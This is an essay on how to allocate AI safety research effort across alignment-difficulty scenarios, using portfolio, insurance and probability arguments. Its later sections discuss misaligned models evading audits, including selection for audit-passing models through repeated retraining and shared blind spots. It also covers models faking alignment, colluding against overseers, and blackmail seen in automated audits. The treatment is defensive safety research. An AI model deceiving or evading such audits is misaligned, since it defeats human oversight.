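# Dividing AI safety effort between easy and hard alignment scenarios when failure cannot be undone

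## The decision: how to divide safety effort when the difficulty of alignment is unknown

Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Nobody knows how hard this will be for systems that outperform human experts at most things. Existing methods might be nearly enough, or no method might ever work. Researchers disagree widely, and the evidence so far is consistent with a wide range of views.

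People who fund and carry out safety research have to choose what to work on before they know how hard alignment is. A researcher who spends a year refining a method that works if alignment is easy can't spend that year on the problems that matter if it is very hard. Every research budget involves choices like this, but here a mistake could be permanent. If people lose control of a very capable system, the result may be an irreversible loss, after which no later gain, correction or second attempt is possible. Below, "survival" means getting through the arrival of very capable AI without such a loss.

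One worked-out answer is the "portfolio approach" that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The phrase comes from finance, where an investor spreads money over many assets so that no single failure is ruinous. Anthropic wants its research programme to do some good however hard alignment turns out to be, rather than bet on one view of the difficulty.

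### The three scenarios

Anthropic divides the spectrum of alignment difficulty, from very easy to impossible, into three scenarios, exactly one of which is true.

In the easy scenario, which Anthropic calls "optimistic", existing techniques are largely sufficient for alignment. The company names reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers against a written list of principles. Advanced AI then carries very little risk of catastrophe from safety failures, and the main dangers are misuse, the effects of automation and shifts of power between countries. Anthropic says its work matters much less in this case, since catastrophe is unlikely whatever it does. Its alignment research would bring forward the benefits of AI and reduce some near-term harms, and it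 might turn to helping policymakers.

In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic would try to identify the risks, find safe ways to train powerful systems and share those methods with others. The company expects to get far by improving techniques like Constitutional AI if the problem falls at the easier end of this range. At the harder end, the best hope is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network's computations into a form people can understand.

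In the hard scenario ("pessimistic"), alignment is essentially unsolvable. People cannot control a system that is broadly more intelligent than they are, or give it their values, so they must not build one. Anthropic's role would be to collect evidence that safety techniques fail and to warn governments and other institutions, so that they can prevent the development of dangerous systems. For a slightly milder "near-pessimistic" scenario, Anthropic suggests a collective effort on safety research while AI progress halts.

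In the easy and middle scenarios, people therefore survive because the very capable AI that somebody builds is safe. In the hard scenario, they survive only if nobody builds very capable AI, and research helps by persuading people not to build it.

### Which scenarios get the effort

Anthropic's plan does not use proportional allocation, the simplest way to divide effort, which would give each scenario a share equal to its probability. It could hardly do so, because the company published no probabilities, as a reader noted when Anthropic's text appeared on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed AI risk.

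The scenarios in the plan differ in how much Anthropic expects research to help. It aims to improve matters significantly in the intermediate scenarios, where safety research is "most likely to have an outsized impact". In the pessimistic scenarios, it expects research to change the risk very little, so it focuses mainly on detection and warning. In the optimistic ones, it hopes to be useful but sees less need for technical work. The outside commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that, with this approach, the company looks great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that.

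It is hard to say how much effort each scenario receives, partly because the same project can serve several of them. Anthropic wants its research to produce better techniques for making AI systems safe and better ways of telling how safe a system is. The techniques may avert catastrophe in the middle scenario. If they fail, as they would in the hard scenario, that failure is the warning sign, and the safety measurements help convince other people of it. The harder alignment turns out to be, the more Anthropic expects to rely on testing and understanding models, and the less on new training methods. It also expects its allocation of resources to "rapidly adjust" as it learns which scenario is true.

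One rule in Anthropic's plan, however, gives more weight to the pessimistic scenario. Signs of such a scenario may be sudden and hard to spot, so the company says it should "always act under the assumption that we still may be in such a scenario" until it has sufficient evidence to the contrary. This is weaker than planning as if the pessimistic scenario were known to be true (conditioning on it), which would mean dropping most technical research and campaigning for a halt. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a system is safe. A company could follow it and still spend most of its research budget on the middle scenario, as long as it took no step that would be disastrous in the pessimistic one.

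What would count as sufficient evidence? Anthropic does not say, and its own account suggests that such evidence will be scarce, since the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, makes the difficulty precise. After an observation E,

odds of easy against hard = (earlier odds) × P(E if easy) / P(E if hard).

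Suppose E is that today's models behave well in tests, and that this is equally likely whether alignment is easy or is hard but looks easy. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds don't change, however many tests the models pass. Anthropic reaches much the same conclusion about its own work. If its training methods produced models that passed even very hard tests, it would be in either a very optimistic scenario or one of the most pessimistic. It thinks that telling these apart is nearly impossible with other approaches and "merely very difficult" with interpretability, which it calls a "big, risky bet".

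### How probable each scenario is

The same LessWrong reader asked how likely Anthropic thought each scenario was. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at the company, declined to give an official distribution. He thought that views inside the company averaged out to something close to "a uniform prior over possibilities", which means giving them roughly equal probability, with little evidence so far to shift it. Individual colleagues ranged from very pessimistic to optimistic. He added that a chance of about 33% for the pessimistic scenario would be "absolutely terrifying", and that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against that scenario.

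The 33% deserves some caution because it reflects ignorance more than measurement. It comes from giving three scenarios equal probability, but the scenarios are parts of a continuous spectrum and need not be equally likely.

Taken at face value, though, it confirms that the company was not dividing its effort in proportion to probability, since equal probabilities would have meant a third for each scenario. Olah wrote that Anthropic's research was at that point "in some ways more invested in optimistic scenarios", mainly because he believed extra effort achieved more there, while a "non-trivial portion" went to pessimistic ones. Most of the work on pessimistic scenarios aimed first to recognise when we are in one. Besides interpretability, he mentioned looking for clumsy attempts at deception in models too weak to deceive anyone well, and deliberately supervising a model less closely to see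 whether misalignment develops. He expected more such projects as work on the easier scenarios advanced.

Olah's "optimistic" does not quite match the published plan, which singles out the intermediate scenarios, and he also speaks of "medium difficulty" in the same argument. He seems to mean the easier half of the spectrum. Three labels are too coarse for this, but a graph that Olah posted on Twitter has a finer scale. It shows several views of how hard alignment is, including one labelled as Anthropic's, along an axis with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo (the American Moon programme), P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the open mathematical question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check.

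*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) attempts to quantify the points on the scale, using rough estimates that its author obtained largely from language models. Making steam engines safe took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. Mathematicians have put only some 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into P versus NP without solving it. So the scale tracks the amount of work up to Apollo, but beyond that it tracks how far the problem depends on a conceptual breakthrough that more money and people may not bring. The post puts alignment work to date at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, and its author guesses that the whole problem lies between steam engine and Apollo. The estimates are too rough to confirm that guess. The change in what the scale tracks is more useful, because it suggests why additional research could do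 a lot of good in one region of the scale and very little in another.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even a problem of that size can be fatal if the first serious mistake kills everyone. Its example is the French engineer Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam vehicle without brakes in 1769 and allegedly drove it into a wall. The post gives an off-the-cuff estimate of a 10% chance of extinction from misaligned AI even when alignment is easy and the methods carry over to far more capable systems. Some commenters objected that having to solve a problem at the first attempt makes it harder than the steam engine. This disagreement is partly about what counts as hard. Under either definition, the total work required and the number of attempts allowed are separate quantities, so needing little work does not guarantee survival.

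Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, placed himself on Olah's graph in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025. Hubinger (2025) argued that if developers only need to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, alignment is at the trivial or steam-engine end of the graph, and he did not expect failure there. But he thought it still very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme, and he saw little evidence to rule that out. He was somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he allowed that it could come close. Overall, his view remained near the one the graph labels as Anthropic's.

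His reason is that developers have so far met only the easy versions of the problem. People can still read what current models do and judge whether it was acceptable, and the misaligned models found to date have been bad at hiding it. At the start of 2024 Hubinger had put numbers on three ways in which training might produce a catastrophically misaligned model:

| Route to misalignment | Chance of being catastrophic, early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
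|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on text alone | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Further training that brings out a misaligned persona | 10–15% | Met so far only in an easily detected form |
| Training on long tasks that reward gaining resources and influence | 20–25% | Still the most concerning, and hardly met yet |

These numbers show how slowly the relevant evidence arrives, though they are not probabilities of the three difficulty scenarios. Nearly two years of work lowered the smallest number but provided little evidence about the largest, because developers had done little of the training that worried him most.

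Other senior people at Anthropic have since sounded more hopeful. Jan Leike, who leads its alignment science work, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that he was more optimistic than ever. His main evidence came from automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Claude models improved markedly on this measure between May and November 2025, and simple changes to training nearly eliminated one family of failures, which included blackmail. Yet Leike also described current work as alignment "on easy mode", since people still understand what the models produce, and he called aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem. His results are evidence against a world in which misbehaviour shows up early and resists every fix, but they are much weaker evidence about whether alignment is a hard problem that looks easy at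 this stage.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". A critic, So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, quotes him as telling an interviewer in September 2026 that the chance of things going wrong is "not all that high". That remark is about the overall chance of failure after all efforts to prevent it, whereas Olah's 33% was the chance that alignment is unsolvable. Both could be true if the world would heed a warning. None of these statements assigns a probability to any of the three scenarios, so Olah's informal reply is still the closest thing to a figure from inside the company.

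### Notation and two rival rules

A little notation keeps such quantities apart. Number the scenarios 1 (easy), 2 (middle) and 3 (hard), and for each scenario i let

- p_i be the probability that it is true, so that p_1 + p_2 + p_3 = 1;
- x_i be the effort aimed at it, out of a fixed total X;
- s_i(x_i) be the chance of survival if it is true and it has received effort x_i.

The total chance of survival is then the sum of p_i times s_i(x_i):

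S = p_1 · s_1(x_1) + p_2 · s_2(x_2) + p_3 · s_3(x_3)

Proportional allocation means setting x_i = p_i · X. In the hard scenario, s_3 is the chance that people refrain from building the dangerous system.

As an invented example, if the probabilities of the easy, middle and hard scenarios are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the chances of survival in them are 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, then S = 0.285 + 0.2 + 0.015 = 0.5. Raising survival by ten percentage points adds 0.04 to S in the middle scenario and 0.03 in the hard one. These gains are close, so the choice between them depends mostly on how much effort each ten-point increase takes. Under a uniform prior like the one Olah described, the p_i are equal and don't affect the comparison. People who share that prior and still disagree about where research should go must disagree about how survival responds to effort, or about how to value the outcomes.

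The formula assumes that each piece of work helps in only one scenario, although a single project often helps in several. It also leaves out shared actions, such as training a more capable model, which take effect whichever scenario is true and can change the chance of survival in all three.

X could be divided by either of two rules. The first sends each further unit of effort where it has the greatest effect, measured by p_i times its leverage (the amount by which that unit raises s_i). The second gives the scenarios where failure is worst more effort than their contribution to S would justify. Anthropic's research plan follows the first rule, while its promise to keep acting as though the pessimistic scenario may hold is closer to the second.

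## Test the comparison with a financial portfolio

Neither of these rules relies on diversification, the usual reason for holding a portfolio. An investor who spreads money over several assets can lower her risk without lowering her expected return. Spreading safety effort across difficulty scenarios has no such benefit, so diversification is no reason to give a scenario effort that doesn't raise S, the total chance of survival. Diversification often does help when researchers try several techniques against the same problem and any one of them might be enough.

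### What diversification does for an investor

The standard theory comes from the economist Harry Markowitz. His *Portfolio Selection* (1952) starts with the simplest rule an investor could follow, maximising expected return. A portfolio's expected return is a weighted average of the expected returns on its assets, and an average can't exceed its largest member. An investor who follows this rule therefore puts everything into the asset with the highest expected return and never has a reason to diversify. Markowitz rejected the rule because he thought diversification was plainly sensible. He proposed that investors treat expected return as good and variance as bad. Variance is the average squared distance between the return and its expected value. Its square root, the standard deviation, is what investors usually mean by volatility.

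Suppose an investor puts shares w_1 and w_2 of her money into two assets with volatilities σ_1 and σ_2. Let ρ be the correlation between them, which is 1 if they move in perfect step and 0 if they are uncorrelated. Then

variance = w_1² · σ_1² + w_2² · σ_2² + 2 · w_1 · w_2 · ρ · σ_1 · σ_2

Suppose an investor splits her money equally between two uncorrelated assets with the same expected return and 20% volatility each. The numbers here and in all the worked examples below are invented. The portfolio's variance is 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.02, and its volatility is the square root of that, about 14%. Splitting the money reduces volatility by more than a quarter without lowering the expected return. With a correlation of 0.5, volatility would be about 17%, and with a correlation of 1 it would stay at 20%.

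The number of holdings matters less than how closely they move together. In Markowitz's example, a portfolio of sixty railway shares is less diversified than the same amount of money spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. He made the point again in *Markowitz Revisited* (1976), calling it the "law of the average covariance": if holdings tend strongly to move together, returns will vary widely however many holdings there are. If every pair of the assets with 20% volatility had a correlation of 0.25, even a portfolio of a thousand would have a volatility above 10%.

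### Difficulty scenarios as holdings

Diversification helps an investor only if her holdings pay out in the same world and gains on some can make up for losses on others. It also matters that losses are usually partial, that she can invest again next year, and that her holdings don't affect one another. Research aimed at different difficulty scenarios has trouble meeting each of these conditions.

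An investor who owns shares in an airline and an oil company owns both in every possible future. If oil becomes expensive, she can sell some of her oil shares to cover what she lost on the airline. But only one difficulty scenario can turn out to be true. If alignment is hard, a method that would have worked had it been easy produces no gains to offset the failure.

Expected values still add up across scenarios. If one project adds 0.03 to S through the easy scenario and another adds 0.04 through the middle one, together they add 0.07. That sum is the right guide before anyone knows which scenario is true. But a gain in one scenario cannot offset a loss in another afterwards, because only one scenario will turn out to be true.

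Hedging can make sense even when only one of the possible scenarios will turn out to be true. A farmer who can't tell whether the summer will be wet or dry may plant half his land with a crop suited to each. This works because half a harvest will feed his family either way. No such partial result is possible if the only outcomes are survival and irreversible loss.

An AI failure that can't be undone also leaves no chance to try again. Markowitz's model covers a single period, so it doesn't assume repeated investment, but in practice investors can tolerate volatility in large part because they can keep investing. A pension fund that loses 20% in one year has decades to recover. Even Kelly betting, a rule for how much of one's money to stake on each of a long series of bets, is meant for gamblers who can keep betting.

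The remaining condition is that holdings do not affect one another. Markowitz notes that his result about the expected-return rule requires the return an investor anticipates from an asset not to depend on her own portfolio. This is reasonable for someone buying a few railway shares. In research, the return on a line of work changes as more people join it, which can itself be a reason to spread effort. Work aimed at one scenario can also change the chance of survival in another. Anthropic mentions a long-running debate over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also makes money, "really" was safety research. The company believes it was, since later safety methods build on it. Yet a method that makes models easier to sell may also bring dangerous models sooner. If a unit of such work raises the chance of survival by two percentage points in the easy scenario and lowers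 it by three in the hard one, and the two scenarios are equally probable, the work lowers S.

### Risk aversion when there are only two outcomes

Many people would still feel that a stake this large calls for caution, and that caution means spreading. Suppose the only possible outcomes are survival and irreversible loss. Let u be a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much someone values it. The expected utility of an allocation is

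EU = S · u(survival) + (1 − S) · u(loss) = u(loss) + S · [u(survival) − u(loss)]

For anyone who prefers survival, the bracket is positive, so EU rises exactly when S does. A very cautious person and a reckless one therefore rank every allocation in the same order. Both should maximise the probability of survival, and spread effort only if spreading it achieves that maximum. Making the loss a thousand times worse enlarges the bracket but doesn't change the order.

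Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. A lopsided allocation gives a 90% chance of survival if it is easy and 10% if it is hard, while an even allocation gives 50% in both cases. The overall chance of survival is 50% under either allocation. The even one looks safer because it avoids the 10% case, but it only evens out the chance of survival across scenarios and doesn't change the spread of actual outcomes. If a small change made the lopsided allocation 92% and 10%, its overall chance of survival would be 51%, and even the most risk-averse person should choose it.

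Minimizing variance, Markowitz's measure of risk, can mean preferring certain loss to a chance of survival. If survival counts as 1 and loss as 0, the variance of the outcome is S · (1 − S), where S is the probability of survival, so it is zero when either outcome is certain. Someone who scored allocations as S minus twice the variance would choose certain loss, which scores 0, over a 10% chance of survival, which scores 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08. An investor can use variance as a rough stand-in for danger because her returns spread out on both sides of a tolerable average, but that doesn't work when there are only two outcomes and they differ so much in value.

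The argument takes the probabilities of the scenarios as given. Somebody who distrusts them might favour the even allocation because its 50% doesn't depend on the true odds between easy and hard. The formula for risk aversion doesn't capture this distrust.

### Outcomes in between, and the price of waiting

The assumption that there are only two outcomes is close to one that philosophers have debated. Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential). *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) traces the appeal of Maxipok to an assumption it calls Dichotomy, which is that possible futures fall into one cluster of very good ones and one of nearly worthless ones, and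 that nothing people do can produce a future in between. If that were so, according to Forethought's shorter *Against Maxipok*, only moving probability from the bad cluster to the good one would matter.

The authors reject Dichotomy. In their main counterexample, the governments of the world can form a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural variety, making the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. If the future without this government is worth 100 if humanity survives, declining to form it gives an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, and forming it gives 95. Under Maxipok, they should still form it, because only the one-point gain in the chance of survival counts.

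They separate the two effects in a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people avoid it, with the subscript x for an action and b for a baseline in which nobody acts. The action's total effect is

(P_x − P_b) · K_b + P_x · (K_x − K_b)

The part before the plus sign comes from making survival more likely, and the part after it comes from making the surviving world better or worse. For the world government, they are +1 and −5. Dichotomy amounts to assuming that the second part is always small, which seems doubtful for AI. People could keep control of their AI systems and still give permanent power to a small group, and how good that world would be would depend a lot on who was in the group.

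Risk aversion can again affect the choice once outcomes between the best and the worst are possible. Suppose two research programmes each give an 80% chance of survival. Under the first, the surviving world always has half the value of the best possible future. Under the second, it is equally likely to have 90% or 10% of that value. Both programmes offer the same chance of survival and the same average value, but a risk-averse person has good reason to prefer the first because its results vary less.

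Delay introduces a similar trade-off. Suppose that postponing very capable AI raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81% but reduces the surviving world's value by 2%, perhaps because cures arrive too late for some people. Someone who maximises average value would reject the delay, since it gives 0.81 × 98, about 79.4, while going ahead gives 0.8 × 100 = 80. Suppose instead that her utility is the square root of value, which makes her moderately risk-averse. She then compares 0.81 × √98, about 8.02, with 0.8 × √100 = 8, and accepts the delay. Her attitude to risk changes the decision here, which it could not do when only survival was at stake.

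Risk-averse people do not always pay more for prevention. *The prevention puzzle* (Bleichrodt, 2022) reviews fifty years of economic theory and finds that the effect of risk aversion is complex and that clear predictions are hard to derive. One reason is that prevention can fail after someone has paid for it. Suppose a person with $100 has a 50% chance of losing $80 and can pay $10 to reduce that chance to 35%. Paying raises her average wealth from $60 to $62, but it also lowers her worst result from $20 to $10. If she has logarithmic utility, a common model of risk aversion, she would not pay. This complication mostly disappears when the loss is irreversible, because nobody would be left to need the money, but it matters for smaller disasters, whose survivors would have less money left.

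### Hedging as insurance

A defender of the portfolio comparison could accept that the scenarios are mutually exclusive and reply that insurance works in exactly such cases. A house either burns down or doesn't, and the owner gives up some money if it doesn't in order to receive money if it does. People don't consider this foolish just because only one of the two outcomes can happen.

Insurance moves wealth from one possible outcome to another, so its value depends on what wealth can do in the outcome where it pays out. In *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, Cook and Graham (1977) analyzed this for things that have no substitute on the market, such as family photographs, good health or the life of a child. They modeled a person as having one utility function for wealth if she keeps the thing and another if she loses it. When insurance is actuarially fair, meaning that premiums equal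 expected payouts, she buys enough that one more dollar would be worth the same to her whether she keeps the thing or loses it.

A risk-averse person offered insurance at a fair price would fully insure a replaceable object, but would buy less than full cover for most irreplaceable ones. In Cook and Graham's example, a household would insure each member for roughly that person's financial contribution plus the cost of a funeral. Its demand for insurance on a dependent child would be negative, even though the parents would give a great deal to keep the child alive, because money would do little to repair the loss if the child died.

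The extreme case is an irreversible loss that nobody survives. Another dollar would then be worth nothing to anyone, so people would buy no insurance against it, even at an actuarially fair price. Cook and Graham also define two prices for an irreplaceable thing. One is the most a person would pay to avoid losing it, which is limited by her wealth. The other is the smallest payment that would fully compensate her, which can be infinite when a life is at stake. Life insurance is still worth buying because the family collects the money, but that reason disappears if the family, the insurer and everyone else die too.

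The difficulty appears well before that extreme. Ihori and McGuire point out in *National Adversity* (2008) that market insurance for entire countries is usually unavailable. They build on the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker's distinction between market insurance, "self-insurance" (reducing the size of a possible loss) and "self-protection" (reducing its probability). A country that can't buy insurance can still do the other two, for example by storing grain to make a famine less severe or building dykes to make a flood less likely.

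Safety research aimed at the hard scenario is more like building dykes than buying insurance. Anthropic's plan to collect evidence and warn governments is meant to prevent a catastrophe, and would compensate nobody after one. Prevention is a good reason to do this work, but S already includes that benefit, as the probability of the hard scenario times the rise in s_3, so calling the work insurance adds no further reason to fund it. If a catastrophe would leave survivors who could rebuild, preparations to limit the damage would have a separate value, but then the loss would not be irreversible in the sense used here.

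### Several methods against one problem

Diversification helps much more within a single scenario, because all the methods are used in the same world and one success can make up for the other failures. Suppose alignment is of middling difficulty and researchers have three methods, each with a 40% chance of being enough. If the methods succeed or fail independently, all three fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so at least one works with probability 78%.

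The same calculation does not work across scenarios, because only one scenario will turn out to be real and the work done for the other two will not help. If people have a 40% chance of survival in each of the three difficulty scenarios, their total chance is 40%, whatever the probabilities of the scenarios are.

The 78% also depends on independence. If one shared flaw defeats all three methods whenever it defeats any of them, trying all three gives 40%, the same as trying one. Cases in between are more realistic. Suppose there is some probability that a flaw common to every method exists, that the methods are independent if it doesn't, and that each method still has a 40% chance overall:

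| Chance that a shared flaw defeats every method | At least one of three works | At least one of ten works |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78% | 99% |
| 30% | 64% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 40% |

If there is a 30% chance that all the methods share a fatal flaw, adding more of them cannot raise the chance of success above 70%. This is the same problem as in Markowitz's railway example. Adding seven more methods of the same kind raises the chance of success by six percentage points, while a single method without the flaw could help in the 30% of cases where all the others are useless.

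Spreading effort across methods also has a drawback, because each method gets less attention. Suppose that putting everything into one method would give it a 60% chance of success. Three independent methods, each with a third of the effort, would give the same chance of at least one success if each had about a 26% chance, since 1 − 0.74³ is about 0.6. Spreading is therefore better if a third of the effort gives each method more than a 26% chance, which is a little under half of the original 60%. Some methods would meet that condition, but others, such as those that need one very large experiment, might have no chance at all with a third of the effort.

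### Plans with many conditions

Each additional independent condition that a plan needs lowers its chance of success. A plan that needs eight, each 90% likely, succeeds with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

The number eight comes from a list in Michael Dickens's *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026), but the probabilities don't. Dickens examined the safety plan that Google published in April 2025, which he thought was the best from any leading AI company, and counted eight things that must be true for it to work. For example, capabilities must improve without large jumps, there must be time to develop protections once stronger abilities appear, and tests must be able to reveal dangerous abilities. Google must also spend enough of its computing power on using AI for alignment research, even though other uses would bring in more money. Dickens calls this a depth-first plan because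 it follows a single path and fails if any step fails. He drafted the essay soon after Google's plan came out and published it a year later, and he notes that he hadn't checked companies' plans again before publishing.

The 43% should not be read as an estimate of Google's chances. Dickens says in a footnote that the joint probability of all the conditions is what matters, and that the number of conditions is only a rough guide to it. Eight conditions that are each 90% likely could all hold with a probability anywhere from 20%, if their failures never coincide, to 90%, if they always do. A tendency for failures to coincide therefore helps a plan that needs every condition to hold, but hurts a plan that needs only one of several methods to work.

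Dickens wants a broader plan, in which people take an action X that depends on condition A, an action Y that works even if A is false but depends on B, and an action Z that works even if both are false but depends on C. The plan would then survive the failure of any two of these conditions. Google's plan already has a little of this breadth. Google aims to train models that don't pursue misaligned goals, and separately to limit what a model could do if it were misaligned anyway. One of the eight conditions can also be met in any of three ways: the AI that helps with alignment research is aligned, its misalignment is easy to spot, or people can use it safely even if it isn't aligned. Dickens would like the same breadth at every level, especially at the top, where the branches carry the most probability.

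His scheme covers both spreading effort across scenarios and spreading it across methods, but the two have different value. If A is "our tests reveal dangerous abilities" and B is "interpretability tools detect deception", both can be true at once, and then X and Y back each other up. If A is "alignment is easy" and B is "alignment is hard", only one can be true, so X and Y never back each other up. Taking both actions still has some value because it provides a plan for each case, but in the hard case the chance of survival depends on Y alone.

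One reader of *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* proposed writing many texts that depict AI systems behaving well and giving those texts extra weight in training. The reader thought a large effect unlikely, but argued that enough low-effort measures might together have a good chance of working if they don't interfere with one another. If ten measures were independent and each had a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be about 40%. Another reader asked what a breadth-first plan could look like. This reader argued that nothing will help if a single training run can produce a wildly superhuman system without warning, and that otherwise people need a chain of AI systems, each of which reliably aligns its successor. If that is right, every broad plan depends on such a chain, and breadth elsewhere helps less than it appears to.

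### Parallel audits

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay on Anthropic's alignment blog, proposes building "many largely-independent lines of defense" to catch a misaligned model when training has gone wrong. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The author, an Anthropic researcher who gives the opinions as his own, doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time to be confident that a given training method works.

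Developers would train a model in the ordinary way and audit it at several points with many methods in parallel. They might examine its internal representations, try to provoke bad behaviour, and prompt it outside its usual role as an assistant. If an audit found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. Once the model passed, they would release it gradually and keep monitoring it. If their attempts kept failing in consistent ways, they would change plans and explain as well as they could why alignment looked intractable. The author thinks no single audit is reliable enough, but expects about half a dozen good ones to expose any dangerous misalignment in an early system of roughly human-expert ability.

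The protection from using several audits depends heavily on their being "largely-independent". If each of six audits misses a misaligned model 20% of the time, and they miss independently, the model gets past all six about once in 16,000 attempts. If a shared blind spot makes them all fail together, it gets past once in five. The essay discusses this weakness and suggests that researchers who know all the audits should try to build a misaligned model that passes them. Success would show that the audits need work, but failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because the researchers can try only a few of the many ways in which a model could be misaligned.

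Repetition creates another problem, which depends on the difficulty scenario. Each time developers retrain a model because it failed an audit, they apply some selection in favour of models that evade audits. In a scenario so hard that every attempt produces a misaligned model, any model that passes is misaligned. With six such independent audits, the chance that at least one model has passed after a thousand attempts is about 6%. With two audits, the chance is 34% after ten attempts. The real chances would probably be higher, since developers learn from each failure what the audits look for. The author similarly judges that developers could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times with excellent versions of all the audits he lists, while a handful of repetitions might be enough for failure with only two or three.

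He aims the proposal mainly at the intermediate scenarios and expects less from it in harder ones, where it could at least provide evidence of danger. He also expects it to stop working for systems that reason about AI safety much better than people do, since they might get past the audits in ways no human tester would think of. He hopes trustworthy human-level systems will be doing much of the research by then.

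### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Nobody has measured how strongly the failures of different alignment techniques are correlated, but Dung and Mai (2025) make a first attempt to reason about it in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They start from defence in depth, the engineering practice of stacking several protections so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail in one case in ten billion. If their failures always coincide, all ten will fail in one case in ten.

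Dung and Mai took seven techniques and asked whether each might fail under seven conditions:

- developers are unwilling or unable to pay the "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance that a safe system involves;
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps;
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- AI systems collude with one another against their overseers;
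- training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly (emergent misalignment);
- judging whether work is good is not much easier than doing it;
- a model carries the lessons of alignment training over to new situations in a dangerous way.

Their results, counted up, look like this:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
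| Learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers | 5 |
| Learning from AI feedback | An AI rates them against written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue and a human picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter concepts inside the model | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system without goals explains and predicts | 1, and 2 unclear |
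| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AIs, then trains on the result | 2 |

The techniques in the first three rows are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. They also share five of the seven conditions, so using all three is closer to having one protection than three. Anthropic names two of them, learning from human feedback and from AI feedback, as largely sufficient in its optimistic scenario. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses tend to be expensive. A company racing its competitors is unlikely to pay for Scientist AI or iterated amplification, so Dung and Mai suggest public funding for such work. They see more immediate promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because the two share only one definite weakness, dangerous generalisation. It is not yet known whether debate works in practice or whether the two can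 be combined.

The counts do not measure how strongly the techniques' failures are correlated. They give every condition the same weight, and two techniques could be exposed to the same condition and still fail on different occasions. Some entries are also debatable. For instance, the paper's table marks iterated amplification as not exposed to early deception or collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. They also left out audits, monitoring and other ways of limiting the harm a misaligned model can do, which they consider promising additions because they differ so much from the techniques in the table. The independence that the bumpers proposal relies on therefore remains untested.

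Their advice on priorities does not depend on exact numbers. Suppose developers already have a method with a 60% chance of success. A new method with a 50% chance adds nothing if it works only where the old one does. A new method with an independent 20% chance raises the overall chance of success by 0.4 × 0.2, or eight percentage points. Researchers should often prefer the less reliable method if it fails for different reasons, although it would look worse in ordinary tests, where the old method already works.

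The most important factor that alignment methods share may be the difficulty of alignment. Suppose that the easy, middle and hard scenarios have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and that a typical method succeeds 90% of the time if alignment is easy, 40% in the middle scenario and never if it is hard. Averaged over the scenarios, one method has a 43% chance of success. If three such methods were fully independent, the chance that at least one works would be 81%. But if they are independent only within each scenario, the chance is 0.3 × 99.9% + 0.4 × 78.4% + 0.3 × 0%, or 61%. The two extra methods add 18 percentage points, 15 from the middle scenario and three from the easy one. Even a hundred methods could not raise the total above 70%, because they all fail in the hard scenario, where people survive only if they decide not to build the system.

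## Estimate what extra effort achieves in each scenario

If diversification gives no reason to spread effort across scenarios, the main reason left is diminishing returns. The first few people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the last few, so the best scenario for the first unit of effort may not be the best for the tenth. The best way to divide a budget therefore depends on how much a unit of effort raises the chance of survival in each scenario, and on how quickly that gain shrinks as effort increases.

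### Equal marginal returns

Suppose a funder moves a small amount of effort from scenario j to scenario i. The total chance of survival, S, rises if

p_i · s_i′(x_i) > p_j · s_j′(x_j)

Here s_i′(x_i) is the leverage of one more unit in scenario i when it already has x_i units, and each side of the inequality is a marginal return. As long as two marginal returns differ, the funder can raise S by moving effort to the scenario with the higher one. If returns diminish, each small move narrows the gap, and no further move helps once

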